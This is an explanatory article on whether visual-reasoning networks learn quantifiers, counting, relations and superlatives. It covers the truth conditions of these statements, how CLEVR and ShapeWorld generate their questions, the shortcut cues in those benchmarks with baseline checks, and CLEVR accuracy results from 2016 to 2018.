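# Do visual-reasoning networks learn quantifiers, counting and superlatives from synthetic image questions?

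## Statements about scenes, and what learning them would mean

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, or of judging whether a statement about it is true. Early data sets paired photographs with questions that people had written. Since 2016 researchers have also used synthetic benchmarks, in which a program draws a scene of simple shapes, composes a question and works out the answer from its own record of the scene. CLEVR (2016) uses rendered 3D scenes, while *ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) generates scenes of flat coloured shapes, with statements that are true or false of them. Several neural networks soon scored above 95% on CLEVR. It is less clear what they had learned, because a network could score that highly without learning the meaning of a word such as "two", "most" or "leftmost".

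Take a scene of six shapes in a row. From left to right they are a green circle, a red square, a blue square, a second red square, a red triangle and a red circle. Five kinds of statement about it matter, and each can be true or false:

| Kind | True of the scene | False of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | There is a blue square. | There is a blue circle. |
| Number | Exactly two squares are red. | Exactly two shapes are red. |
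| Quantifier | More than half the squares are red. | More than half the red shapes are squares. |
| Relational | The triangle is to the right of the blue square. | The triangle is to the left of the blue square. |
| Superlative | The leftmost circle is green. | The leftmost square is green. |

Some of the false statements are nearly true. The scene has a blue shape and circles, but no blue circle. Its leftmost shape is green, but not a square. A model that only checks whether each word matches something in the image will accept both statements.

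### Truth conditions

Formal semantics, the study of meaning with the tools of logic, ties the meaning of such a statement to its truth condition: a rule that takes any scene and returns true or false. Write A for the squares and B for the red things. Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, give the conditions for "some" and "every" in first-order logic, the standard logic of "there is an object x" (∃x) and "for all objects x" (∀x):

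- some(A, B): ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)), or "at least one object is both a square and red"
- every(A, B): ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), or "any object that is a square is red"

An existential statement has the first form. The formulas also settle two points that ordinary usage leaves open. "Some squares are red" is true even when all of them are, although listeners often take "some" to mean "some but not all". *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) discusses this habit. "Every pentagon is red" is true of a scene without pentagons, whereas Aristotle took "all" to require that there be at least one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005).

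Number statements are about the size of a set. "Exactly two squares are red" means |A ∩ B| = 2, where A is the set of squares, B is the set of red things, and |A ∩ B| is the number of things in both. "At least two squares are red" means |A ∩ B| ≥ 2. Only the overlap counts, so the order of the two descriptions doesn't matter. If exactly two squares are red, then exactly two red shapes are squares.

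"Most" compares two sizes:

most(A, B): |A ∩ B| > |A − B|

Here A − B is the set of squares that are not red. The scene has two red squares and one that is not red, and 2 > 1. Swapping A and B can now change the result, as the table shows, because the second set becomes the red shapes that are not squares. Two of the four red shapes are squares and two are not, and 2 is not greater than 2. ShapeWorld uses the phrase "more than half", which has the same truth condition, and its other quantifiers ("no", "all", quarters and thirds) also have fixed conditions. Montero and colleagues give "many" and "few" a threshold that shifts with context, so a program could not mark such a statement right or wrong until that threshold was fixed.

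Whether most squares are red does not depend on the circles or the triangle. Linguists call this property conservativity, and it appears to hold for every word like "most" in natural languages. Experimenters can use it to identify parts of a test scene that they can change without changing the right answer.

No first-order sentence has the truth condition of "most". The standard reference is Barwise and Cooper's *Generalized quantifiers and natural language* (1981). As Geurts points out in *Unary quantification revisited*, they also proved that this holds even if the logic gains a symbol for "more than half of everything there is". The basic result has a short proof that uses a game. A first-order sentence has a fixed depth k, the largest number of ∃ and ∀ symbols nested inside one another, which limits how many objects it can compare at once. The game uses two scenes that contain only squares.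 The first has k + 1 red squares and k blue ones, and the second has k of each. On each of k turns, one player picks a square from either scene, and the other answers with a square of the same colour from the other scene. If the first player picks a new square, the answer must also be new, and if the first player repeats a square, the second repeats the one paired with it. Both scenes have at least k squares of each colour, so the second player can always answer. A theorem states that if the second player can always last k turns, every sentence of depth k has the same truth value in both scenes. But most squares are red in the first scene and not in the second, so no sentence of depth k can express "most", and the argument works for any k.

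The proof that first-order logic cannot express "most" needs scenes of unlimited size, and benchmarks do not have those. The training images in Kuhnle and Copestake's 2018 experiments hold at most 15 objects, and for scenes that small a long first-order sentence can express "most squares are red": there is one square and it is red, or there are two and both are red, or there are three and at least two are red, and so on. A network could in principle encode something like this list and score perfectly up to 15 objects, with no basis for an answer at 16. The logical result therefore does not rule out a high score on the benchmark, but it is relevant to scenes larger than any in training.

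The same divide appears in the machines needed to check each statement one square at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "every" needs only a machine with two states, which stays in the first until it reaches a square that is not red. "Most" needs a machine whose memory can grow with the scene. *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (2019) describes experiments by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence item by item and carry a running state, nonetheless learned to verify various quantifiers. According to *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), these networks received a symbolic encoding of the scene and a label for the quantifier, not an image. The experiments therefore test whether a network can compute the condition from a clean description, but not whether it can do so from pixels.

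Set sizes alone don't determine whether a relational statement is true. "The triangle is to the right of the blue square" requires the triangle's horizontal position to exceed the square's. If the statement is true, swapping the two shapes makes it false without changing any count. Some relations involve three objects, such as "closer to the X than", which requires comparing two distances. ShapeWorld can generate this relation too, according to *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* (2019).

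A superlative picks out one object by comparing it with a whole set, and then attributes a property to it. Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues (2025), in *Superlatives in Context*, describe superlatives as set comparisons in which something has the smallest or largest value. For "the leftmost circle is green" the condition is:

∃x (circle(x) ∧ green(x) ∧ ∀y ((circle(y) ∧ y ≠ x) → x is to the left of y))

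This is a first-order sentence, so superlatives do not have the logical difficulty of "most". Their difficulty is the ∀y inside the ∃x. The chosen circle has to be further left than every other circle, so comparing one pair is enough to verify the statement only if there are just two circles. Adding a yellow circle at the far left would make the statement false, even though the green circle hasn't changed. The noun determines which objects are compared. Semanticists call this set the comparison class. Krasikova, in *Definiteness in Superlatives*, writes it into the formula as a separate set C and requires that no other mountain in C be as high as the highest one. A superlative is odd when its comparison class has only one member, and ShapeWorld generates superlatives only if at least two objects fit the noun.

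### The networks

A typical VQA network takes an image and a question and returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list. The list is "true" and "false" for ShapeWorld and 28 one-word answers for CLEVR. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) compares most of the designs that later experiments use.

The simplest network is the CNN+LSTM baseline. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. An LSTM turns the question into a single vector. A small classifier then uses the image features and the question vector to pick the answer. Because the two are combined only in the classifier, the image features don't depend on the question.

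Stacked attention uses the question earlier. The network weights each image location by how well it fits the question, then takes the weighted average of the features. It repeats this once, with the first result added to the question. Two rounds suit a question such as "what colour is the thing left of the cube?", where the network must find one object before another.

A relation network applies the same small network to every pair of image locations, together with the question, and adds up the results before classifying. This built-in comparison closely fits relational statements, but it requires a lot of computation, because a 14 by 14 grid has 196 locations and so 38,416 ordered pairs. For a superlative, the sum has to combine many pairwise comparisons into one answer about the whole set.

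MAC (Memory, Attention and Composition), by Hudson and Manning, is a chain of identical cells. At each step, a cell selects some words of the question, uses them to select part of the image, and updates a memory vector that it passes to the next cell. The number of steps is fixed in advance, but the network receives no supervision on what each step should do.

In FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, the question changes how the CNN processes the image. For each feature map F_c the question determines a scale γ_c and an offset β_c, and the network replaces the map with

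FiLM(F_c) = γ_c · F_c + β_c

Suppose one map has the value 0.9 at red objects and 0.2 at blue ones. With γ = 2 and β = −1, these values become 0.8 and −0.6, and the next operation sets negative numbers to zero, so only the red objects remain. With γ = 0 and the same β, the whole map would become zero. The model of Perez and colleagues does this in four successive blocks with 128 maps each. Every map has its own scale and offset, so the question affects the model only through 1,024 numbers. Within a map, the scale and offset are the same at every location, so the model receives position separately, through two extra maps with the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Before the final classifier, it keeps only the highest value of each map. That operation by itself preserves whether a feature occurs but not how often, so any count must have formed earlier.

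Kuhnle and Copestake call FiLM and similar designs "one-glance" networks, because they run a fixed sequence of computations however complicated the scene is. They conclude that such networks cannot learn exact counting, which is a recursive procedure. That seems right for scenes of unlimited size but too strong for scenes of at most 15 objects, since a network could add up the outputs of 15 detectors in a single step. Whether training produces anything like that is an empirical question.

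Program-based models first translate the question into a list of steps, for instance "select the cubes, select what is to the right of them, count". In a neural module network, each step is a small trainable network, and the model assembles these modules anew for each question. NS-VQA (Neural-Symbolic VQA) also converts the image into a symbolic list of objects, and ordinary code runs the program on that list. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) cites a CLEVR accuracy of 99.8% for NS-VQA and notes that it relies heavily on prior knowledge of the task. This reliance matters for claims about learned meanings, because NS-VQA learned to parse questions and recognise objects, but a programmer wrote its meaning of "count". A neural module network has to learn that meaning, though it is often trained with example programs, which FiLM and MAC do not use.

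Pretrained vision-language models (VLMs) came later and are much larger. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors, and a language model takes these vectors and the question and writes its answer as text. VLMs are first trained on huge collections of text and images, so the experimenter usually does not know which combinations of shapes, colours and numbers the training data already included. Montero and colleagues distinguish "instruct" models from "thinking" models, which are trained further, by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, to write out long chains of intermediate steps. A thinking model can list the objects one by one in its text before it gives a number.

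### Training and scoring

Training adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. An iteration is one such adjustment, made on one batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Perez and colleagues used batches of 64 and trained for at most 80 epochs. With batches of that size, 200,000 examples make 3,125 iterations per epoch. ShapeWorld can also generate new images throughout training, in which case no example needs to repeat and training length can only be measured in iterations.

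*Going Beneath the Surface* (2019), which applies ShapeWorld to image captioning, uses a typical split of about 200,000 training examples, 4,096 validation examples and 4,096 test examples. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, then report accuracy on the test set, which played no part in those choices. The test set usually comes from the same distribution as the training data, so it measures performance on new scenes of a familiar kind. In their 2017 paper, Kuhnle and Copestake deliberately used different distributions. For statements of number and quantity, they trained on scenes of three, four, five and seven objects, validated on scenes of six and tested on scenes of eight.

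Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would achieve. If half the statements in a test are true, it is 50%. CLEVR has 28 possible answers, but guessing can do much better than 1 in 28 (under 4%), because the wording of a question rules out most of the answers and makes some of the rest more likely. An LSTM that received only the questions scored 46.8%. Researchers call such a model a blind baseline, and a CLEVR score means little without comparison to that figure.

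### Reasoning or pattern matching

People who report high scores on these benchmarks tend to say that the network reasons, while sceptics tend to say that it matches patterns. Experiments can test these claims if each is defined by what it predicts. For this purpose, a model reasons to the extent that its answers follow the statement's truth condition, including on scenes and statements unlike those in its training data, and it matches patterns to the extent that its answers follow shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the benchmark but aren't part of the statement's meaning. In 2018, Kuhnle and Copestake adopted a method from experimental psychology that doesn't require examining the network's internals. The experimenter works out which conditions should affect a given mechanism and which should not, builds test scenes accordingly, and compares the network's accuracy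 on them. This method can also distinguish between mechanisms that always agree on the correct answer. For example, one can verify "most" by comparing two totals or by pairing objects off, and different scenes are hard for each.

Guessing from the wording is the easiest shortcut to control for. If each statement in a test comes with as many scenes that make it false as scenes that make it true, a model that relies on wording alone scores 50%, while one that computes the truth condition is unaffected. Kuhnle and Copestake worried about such guessing from the start, since some earlier VQA systems could answer complex questions without using the image at all. But this balance removes only the cues in the text. If most shapes are red, red usually covers most of the coloured area too, so a model could learn to compare areas instead of numbers. The 2018 experiments include an option that makes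 the more numerous objects smaller, so that both kinds cover the same area on average.

When numbers grow beyond the training range, a model with a stored list of cases should fail abruptly, while a model that counts exactly should stay accurate as long as it can still make out the objects. A model might also estimate, which makes any decline in accuracy harder to interpret. People estimate when they see a scene for only a fifth of a second, using an approximate number system whose error grows with the quantity. Adults typically tell 7 objects from 8 about 75% of the time, and do better when the ratio is less even. A network with a similar system would also get worse as the numbers grew and the difference stayed the same, but gradually and in line with the ratio. It would be harsh to call this pattern matching, since the system does represent quantity. However, the network would still get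 40 against 39 wrong nearly half the time, which the truth condition of "most" does not allow.

Recombination tests whether a network has learned separate meanings for the parts of a description. For example, researchers can leave red squares out of the training images, keep red circles and blue squares, and then test the network on statements about red squares. A network that has learned "red" and "square" as independent conditions should be almost as accurate on these statements as on those about familiar combinations, while one that has learned a separate template for each coloured shape will have no template for red squares. Bahdanau and colleagues apply the same idea to phrases. Someone who understands "the object that is the same size as the brown cube" can be expected to understand it inside a longer description. Philosophers and linguists call this ability systematicity.

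The remaining prediction is that a model's answer should not change when the scene changes in ways irrelevant to the statement. Recolouring the triangle in the six-shape scene green leaves "more than half the squares are red" true, by conservativity, but recolouring one red square blue makes it false. A model that follows the truth condition should keep its answer in the first case and reverse it in the second. Both tests are necessary because a model that never changes its answer passes the first trivially. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the statement. Moving the shapes around does not affect the truth of any quantifier statement, but it can change the truth of a relational or superlative one. A small loss of accuracy after an irrelevant change is not conclusive evidence against a model, since spacing, density and size also affect human estimates of number.

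These four predictions are largely independent, so a model may support the reasoning side on some and the pattern-matching side on others. It might handle withheld colour and shape combinations without trouble but still judge number only roughly, or count reliably to five and fail at six. The CLEVR models scored 97 to 99%, far higher than guessing from the questions alone could explain, yet the same models often failed when Bahdanau and colleagues put familiar phrases into unfamiliar combinations.

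## Building a question set that resists shortcuts

A synthetic benchmark can block many shortcuts before training begins, because one program controls both the scenes and the questions. The risk is that any regularity in the program affects every example it produces. CLEVR and ShapeWorld take different precautions, but some cues remain in both.

### How CLEVR makes a question

As Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues describe in *CLEVR* (2016), each of the 100,000 images starts as a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes, positions and spatial relations. The generator places three to ten objects at random positions and gives each one of three shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours. Objects may not intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and small margins between them keep "left" and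 "behind" from becoming ambiguous. The graphics program Blender then renders the scene, with slight variations in camera position and lighting from image to image. One object counts as "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's direction on the ground, however far apart the two are sideways.

Next the generator chooses one of 90 question families. Each family has one template for the program and an average of four for the wording. One scene in the paper's appendix has a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube at the front. A simplified template for a question about it might be "What colour is the X that is R the Y?", where X and Y stand for shapes and R for a spatial relation. Real templates also have slots for size, colour and material. They can have up to 19 slots in all, many of which can stay empty.

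Most ways of filling the slots give a useless question, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of slots. The generator therefore uses a depth-first search: it fills one slot, checks the result against the scene graph, and moves on only if the check succeeds. In this scene "sphere" fails for Y because there is no sphere, and "cube" fails because there are two. "Cylinder" fits exactly one object. With "behind" for R and "cube" for X, the question becomes "What colour is the cube that is behind the cylinder?" Its program runs on the scene graph like this:

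| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | all three objects |
| filter shape: cylinder | a set with one member, the cylinder |
| unique | the cylinder |
| relate: behind | a set with one member, the large cube |
| filter shape: cube | the same set |
| unique | the large cube |
| query colour | brown |

The generator also has to avoid ill-posed and degenerate questions. A question is ill-posed if a description that should fit one object fits none or several, as would happen here if two cubes stood behind the cylinder. It is degenerate if part of it isn't needed to find the answer. Without the small cube in the scene, "the cube" would already identify the large one, and a network could ignore the cylinder. A generation script on the first author's GitHub account, jcjohnson, is slightly more lenient than the paper. For about 10% of the options it considers at a relational step, the relation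 doesn't narrow anything down. This script may differ in detail from the one that produced the released data.

The last step, rejection sampling, discards questions whose answers are already too common. jcjohnson's script keeps a separate tally of answers for each question family. It drops a new question if its answer has come up more than 1.1 times as often as the second most common answer, or more than five times as often as the median one. So if "brown" is well ahead in its family, the script discards the question about the cube behind the cylinder. Nearly a million questions remain, about 854,000 of them distinct.

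### How ShapeWorld makes a true or false statement

If a network fails on "How many cubes are to the left of the sphere?", it could be failing at counting or at the spatial relation. Kuhnle and Copestake designed ShapeWorld to test such abilities separately, with one kind of statement per dataset. Kuhnle (2020) gives the fullest account in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*. Each of his datasets has 500,000 training examples, plus 10,000 each for validation and testing.

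Here too, the generator creates the scene first. It draws shapes of eight kinds in seven colours, with random positions, rotations, sizes and shades, on a 64 by 64 pixel image. It rejects any placement that would hide more than a quarter of a shape. For number and quantifier statements, each time it draws a shape or colour, it raises the probability of drawing that shape or colour again. Otherwise, few scenes would contain enough squares for a claim about most of them to be interesting.

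The generator builds each statement in two stages. First, without access to the scene, it picks the sentence structure, the number, quantifier or relation, whether the statement will be true or false, and which part to alter if it is false. Then it takes shape and colour words from the scene. It works in this order because scenes usually contain few objects that fit a specific description and many that fit a general one. If the generator took its numbers from the scene, it would produce "one red square" and "four shapes" far more often than "four red squares", and a network could guess the number from the length of the description.

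The generator makes every false statement by altering a true one and checking that the result is false of the scene. In Kuhnle's worked example, the scene has a red circle, a red cross, two yellow crosses and a yellow pentagon. The generator first composes "A circle is a red circle" and then changes one detail to get "A circle is a yellow circle." The scene contains a circle and yellow shapes, so matching single words is not enough to reject the statement.

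It also discards trivial statements, such as "A square is a square", and borderline cases, which it marks with a third truth value, "ambiguous". "To the left of" counts as true only if the horizontal distance between the two shapes exceeds the vertical one. "Bigger" counts as true only if both have the same shape, since people find it hard to compare the areas of different shapes. CLEVR's geometric definitions, by contrast, always give an answer, even where a person might hesitate.

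Finally, Kuhnle reserved all scenes with exactly 5, 10 or 15 objects for ShapeWorld's test set, along with 13 of the 56 combinations of shape and colour, including red squares, green triangles and blue circles. CLEVR does something similar in a separate version, where cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and test.

### Which meanings each set covers

A score can only support a claim about meanings that the questions include, and the two sets overlap less than their similar look suggests.

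| Kind | CLEVR | ShapeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | "Are there any ...?" | "There is a ..." |
| Number | "How many ...?", with answers from 0 to 10; which of two counts is larger, or whether they are equal | zero to five, with "exactly", "not", "at least", "at most", "more than" or "less than" |
| Quantifier | none | "no", "all", and quarters, thirds and halves, with the same modifiers |
| Relational | left, right, behind, in front; same size, colour, material or shape | left, right, above, below, behind, in front; bigger, darker, closer and their opposites; same or different shape or colour |
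| Superlative | none | leftmost, uppermost, biggest, darkest, closest and their opposites |

The gap in CLEVR is partly in its vocabulary, which doesn't include "most" or "all". Its only materials are metal and rubber, so the answer to "Are there more metal cubes than rubber cubes?" is yes exactly when "Most cubes are metal" is true. CLEVR's functions can't express "most" this way for colours, because none of them selects the objects that are not red. Even a perfect CLEVR score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a quantifier or a superlative.

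### Cues in the wording

If a blind baseline, which sees the question but not the image, beats guessing, the wording must contain a cue. Johnson and colleagues used two such baselines: one always gives the most common training answer for the type of question, and the other is an LSTM that receives every word. Comparing them separates the effect of an uneven spread of answers from that of phrasing, because both can benefit from the first but only the LSTM can benefit from the second.

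On questions about an attribute, both baselines score about as well as guessing would (about 50% for size, 12.5% for colour and 33.3% for shape), so the balancing worked there. On existence questions, the first baseline scores 50%, so "yes" and "no" are equally common, but the LSTM scores 60%, so the wording gives away some of the answers. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of the description is the cue, since the answer may be "no" more often for "large red cube" than for "red cube". Balancing each family doesn't remove this cue, because one family contains both short and long descriptions.

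Some link between long descriptions and the answer "no" is hard to avoid, since each added adjective can only shrink the set of objects that fit. The jcjohnson script appears to strengthen this link. For simple existence questions, it takes half of its candidate descriptions from objects in the scene and invents the other half by drawing each attribute at random from the possible values plus "unspecified". Colour has eight values, so an invented description leaves colour out only one time in nine. On average, invented descriptions mention about three of the four attributes, while descriptions from the scene mention a little over two. Most invented descriptions match nothing, so long descriptions tend to go with "no".

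The LSTM also does better than the simpler baseline when a question compares two counts, probably because a longer description tends to fit fewer objects. The answers to counting questions are also unevenly distributed, because large counts are rare in scenes of at most ten objects.

Some of ShapeWorld's answers can also be predicted from the wording alone. In Kuhnle's experiments, an LSTM given only the text reached about 60% accuracy on most datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was at most 62% on every dataset except the one that joins two statements with "and", "or", "if" or "if and only if".

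Most of this comes from the precaution of withholding some combinations, such as red squares, from the training images. "There is a red square" is therefore never true in training, but it can be false, because the generator may turn "There is a red circle" into "There is a red square" when it needs a false statement. A text-only model can learn that any mention of a red square means "false". In the main existential dataset, 7.5% of the validation statements name a withheld combination, and the LSTM classified every one correctly. If half of all statements are true, a model that answers "false" to these and "true" to everything else scores 57.5%. In the dataset with connectives, each statement has two places where a withheld combination can occur, and 14.5% of the statements contain one.

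This cue does more harm than adding a few points to the score. Red squares do appear in the test, so a network that has learned to reject every statement mentioning them will reject true ones. It may then look unable to combine "red" with "square" when it has learned a rule that held throughout its training. The builder can avoid this by also keeping the phrase "red square" out of the training text, but then the test contains both a new kind of object and a new phrase. Either choice is defensible if the builder reports it.

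Near misses can also give away the answer through their text alone. In their 2017 experiments on scenes with several shapes, Kuhnle and Copestake made some false existential statements by combining a colour and a shape that both occurred in the scene, but not on the same object. Their text-only LSTM classified all of these as false, though it got only about half of the true statements right. The cue is probably length again, because a false statement of this kind has to name both a colour and a shape, while a true one can name just one.

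### Cues in the scene

An image-only baseline is less informative on CLEVR than on ShapeWorld. Without the question, nothing indicates whether the answer should be a number, a colour or "yes", and Kuhnle's image-only CNN scored just over 20% on CLEVR. On ShapeWorld, where every answer is "true" or "false", it scored at chance on most datasets. Its best result was 55%, on statements such as "The left square is red", probably because some arrangements of objects make a true statement of this form less likely.

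The text contains more cues to the answer than the images do because of a deliberate choice about how to generate the data. Kuhnle notes that a generator that starts from the scene leaves fewer cues in the image but more in the language, because complex statements seldom fit a random scene. A generator that starts from the statement and builds a matching scene has the opposite problem. He preferred the first approach because he expected cues in elaborately constructed scenes to be harder to find.

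Other shortcuts need both the question and the image, so no blind baseline will find them. One is to skip part of the question. Johnson and colleagues measure how far this works by computing an "effective question", the shortest pruned version of the program that still gives the right answer. In the scene with two brown cubes and a grey cylinder, the original question was "What colour is the cube that is behind the cylinder?" They prune its program from the inside out, each time replacing a larger part with the whole scene.

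- Without "cylinder", the question concerns the cube that is behind anything at all. Two objects are behind something, the large cube and the cylinder, and only one of them is a cube. The answer is still brown.
- Without "behind", it concerns any cube. There are two, but both are brown.
- Without "cube", it concerns every object, and the answers are now brown and grey. This cut goes too far.

The effective question is "What colour is the cube?", which takes four functions instead of seven. The original isn't degenerate, because "the cube" on its own would be ambiguous, but a network that ignores the cylinder still answers correctly.

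For questions about an attribute, Johnson and colleagues found that every model's error rate rose with the question's effective length. Accuracy on the same questions seemed unrelated to the length of the full program, which might mislead readers into thinking that long chains of steps gave the networks no trouble.

Networks can also use an object's position in the image as a shortcut, instead of working out its relation to another object. One CLEVR question is about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. The scene has only one purple cube in its front half, so a network can find it without locating the sphere. To find such questions, Johnson and colleagues changed the relational function in each program so that it ignored the reference object and returned everything in the matching half of the image. If the answer stayed the same, the question didn't require the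 relation. With those questions removed, the stacked-attention network, the best of the early models, did significantly worse on attribute questions. On existence questions, no model beat the baseline that always gives the most common answer.

Kuhnle and Copestake write that their spatial statements almost always require a real comparison of positions, but they give no figure. A network can improve its guesses by using one object's absolute position, even when that position doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a circle and a square have independent, uniformly random horizontal positions, and a network accepts "The circle is to the left of the square" whenever the circle is in the left half of the image. When the circle is in the left half, the square is further right 75% of the time, and when the circle is in the right half, the square is further left equally often. The network is therefore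 correct 75% of the time without locating the square, so a score of 75% on simple spatial statements is weak evidence that a network compares positions.

### Checks before training a full model

The easiest check, which needs no network, is to count how often each answer occurs for each question family, word and description length. In a true-or-false set, this count immediately reveals any phrase that occurs only in false statements. It would have exposed the red-square cue.

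The next check is to train a text-only model and test it on questions it has not seen. Prompting an existing model without the image can miss cues that a model would learn from training on the data. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a procedure for benchmarks that have no training set. They split the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. On VSI-Bench, a set of template-based spatial questions about videos, this training raised the score without the video from 24.7 to 42.7. The answer to more than half of that benchmark's counting questions was "2".

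How the questions are split also matters, because questions about the same scene can share regularities, and CLEVR has ten questions per image. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part of the split, a simpler statistical model's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. They recommend reporting both scores.

The reverse of this test removes the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark for VLMs, includes both versions. For yes-or-no items without the question, the model receives only the image and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no". The way a builder produces negative examples can also give away the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one, the builders had made questions unanswerable by deleting options or using stock phrasing, and a classifier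 could separate the two kinds almost perfectly from the text. In another, a classifier could separate them perfectly without the text, using traces of masking in the pictures. On the paper's own test set, the question-only and image-only classifiers both scored about 48%, close to chance.

Pretrained VLMs should also be tested with the image removed, since they may already know some answers. According to *MMGist* (2026), models without the image answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set about diagrams, correctly. Prior knowledge helps less with questions about random coloured shapes, but a fixed layout can still let a model answer without the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a multiple-choice task about volume with the same layout throughout, and Gemma4-31B scored 100% on it without seeing an image.

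If a model does well from the question text alone, the builder can regenerate the questions or prune them. Pruning needs a control, because shrinking the set can change scores even if it doesn't remove shortcuts. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench, choosing mainly questions that were easy to guess. For a model they had trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. Pruning can also create new imbalances, so the builder has to rerun the text-only test afterwards.

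To test for shortcuts that use both inputs, the builder can write each suspected shortcut as a small program and run it on the scene graphs. One program might accept a statement if every word in it matches something in the scene, another might use only half of the image, and a third might drop the last part of each description. The accuracy of the best shortcut program replaces 50% as the figure a network has to beat. The statements on which that program fails make the most useful test set, and the builder can generate more of them before training begins. Outsiders can run these tests on *CLEVR* too, because its project page offers scene graphs and question programs for the whole training and validation sets.

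## Reading accuracy and training length

The FiLM network has scored 97.7% on CLEVR and 50.6% on ShapeWorld's relational statements, where guessing gives 50%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the data, the settings and the length of training.

### CLEVR scores from 2016 to 2018

CLEVR has about 700,000 training questions and about 150,000 each for validation and testing. The table gives test-set accuracy in per cent, except for the NS-VQA figures, which are from the validation set.

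| Model | Overall | Exist | Count | Query attribute | Compare attributes | Compare numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 41.8 | 50.2 | 34.6 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| LSTM, question only | 46.8 | 61.1 | 41.7 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| CNN+LSTM | 52.3 | 65.2 | 43.7 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 67.1 |
| Stacked attention (2016) | 68.5 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 73.5 |
| People | 92.6 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
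| Relation network (2017) | 95.5 | 97.8 | 90.1 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 93.6 |
| FiLM (2017) | 97.7 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| MAC (2018) | 98.9 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| NS-VQA (2018) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

In 2016, Johnson and colleagues' best network, which used stacked attention, could often name an attribute of one object but was near chance when a question compared two. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, reached 95.5% accuracy with the relation network. They called this "super-human" and took the gains in counting and attribute comparison as evidence of relational reasoning. FiLM then roughly halved the remaining error, and Perez and colleagues concluded that general-purpose layers can learn to reason without built-in comparisons. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention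 Networks for Machine Reasoning*, halved the error again with MAC and credited its chain of small attention steps. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, credited the separation of vision and language from symbolic reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) lists three more models with accuracies between 98.3% and 99.1%.

The mechanisms in these explanations can't all be necessary. If FiLM gets 97.7% without comparing every pair of locations, then high accuracy doesn't require that comparison, and the same argument applies to MAC's chain of steps. The overall score can show that a design is sufficient for the benchmark, but not how the network arrives at its answers.

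Yi and colleagues compared NS-VQA with an earlier module network. After training with 9,000 example programs, the earlier network recovered only about half of the correct programs and tended to produce long, incorrect ones that still led to the right answer. Perez and colleagues list its answer accuracy with that many programs as 88.6%.

To measure human accuracy, Johnson and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 5,500 random test questions and took the majority answer of three workers for each. People did worst at counting and comparing numbers, with about 87% accuracy. They presumably knew what "how many" means, so their errors probably came from haste or partly hidden objects. A network that beats them is more accurate under those conditions, but does not necessarily understand the words better.

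It is also unclear whether vision limited the relation network. When Santoro and colleagues trained a version on exact lists of each object's attributes and coordinates instead of images, it scored 96.4%, hardly better than the 95.5% from pixels. Yet they suspected that the network failed mainly on heavily hidden objects and on questions that require precise positions.

Small gaps near the top of the table mean little because scores vary between training runs. Over five runs, the best FiLM design averaged 97.4% on the validation set, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The choice of test questions matters less and should shift a score by only about a tenth of a point, because the test set is so large. FiLM's scores with pretrained image features (97.7%) and from raw pixels (97.6%) are therefore indistinguishable, but MAC's lead of 1.2 points is probably real.

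Johnson and colleagues warned at the outset that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself, because a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on it and fail elsewhere. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) reports that the relation network's performance drops on more complex data sets. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) sort benchmarks for models that handle both images and text into four levels. They place CLEVR on the second level, as an earlier diagnostic test with controlled construction. They also credit it with the idea of pairing questions with programs, which was later used in GQA, a benchmark based on photographs. For current models, they turn to broader tests such as MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. Going into 2026, CLEVR is useful as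 a controlled diagnostic and as a pattern for new tests, but another near-perfect overall score would add almost nothing to what is known.

### Questions that people wrote

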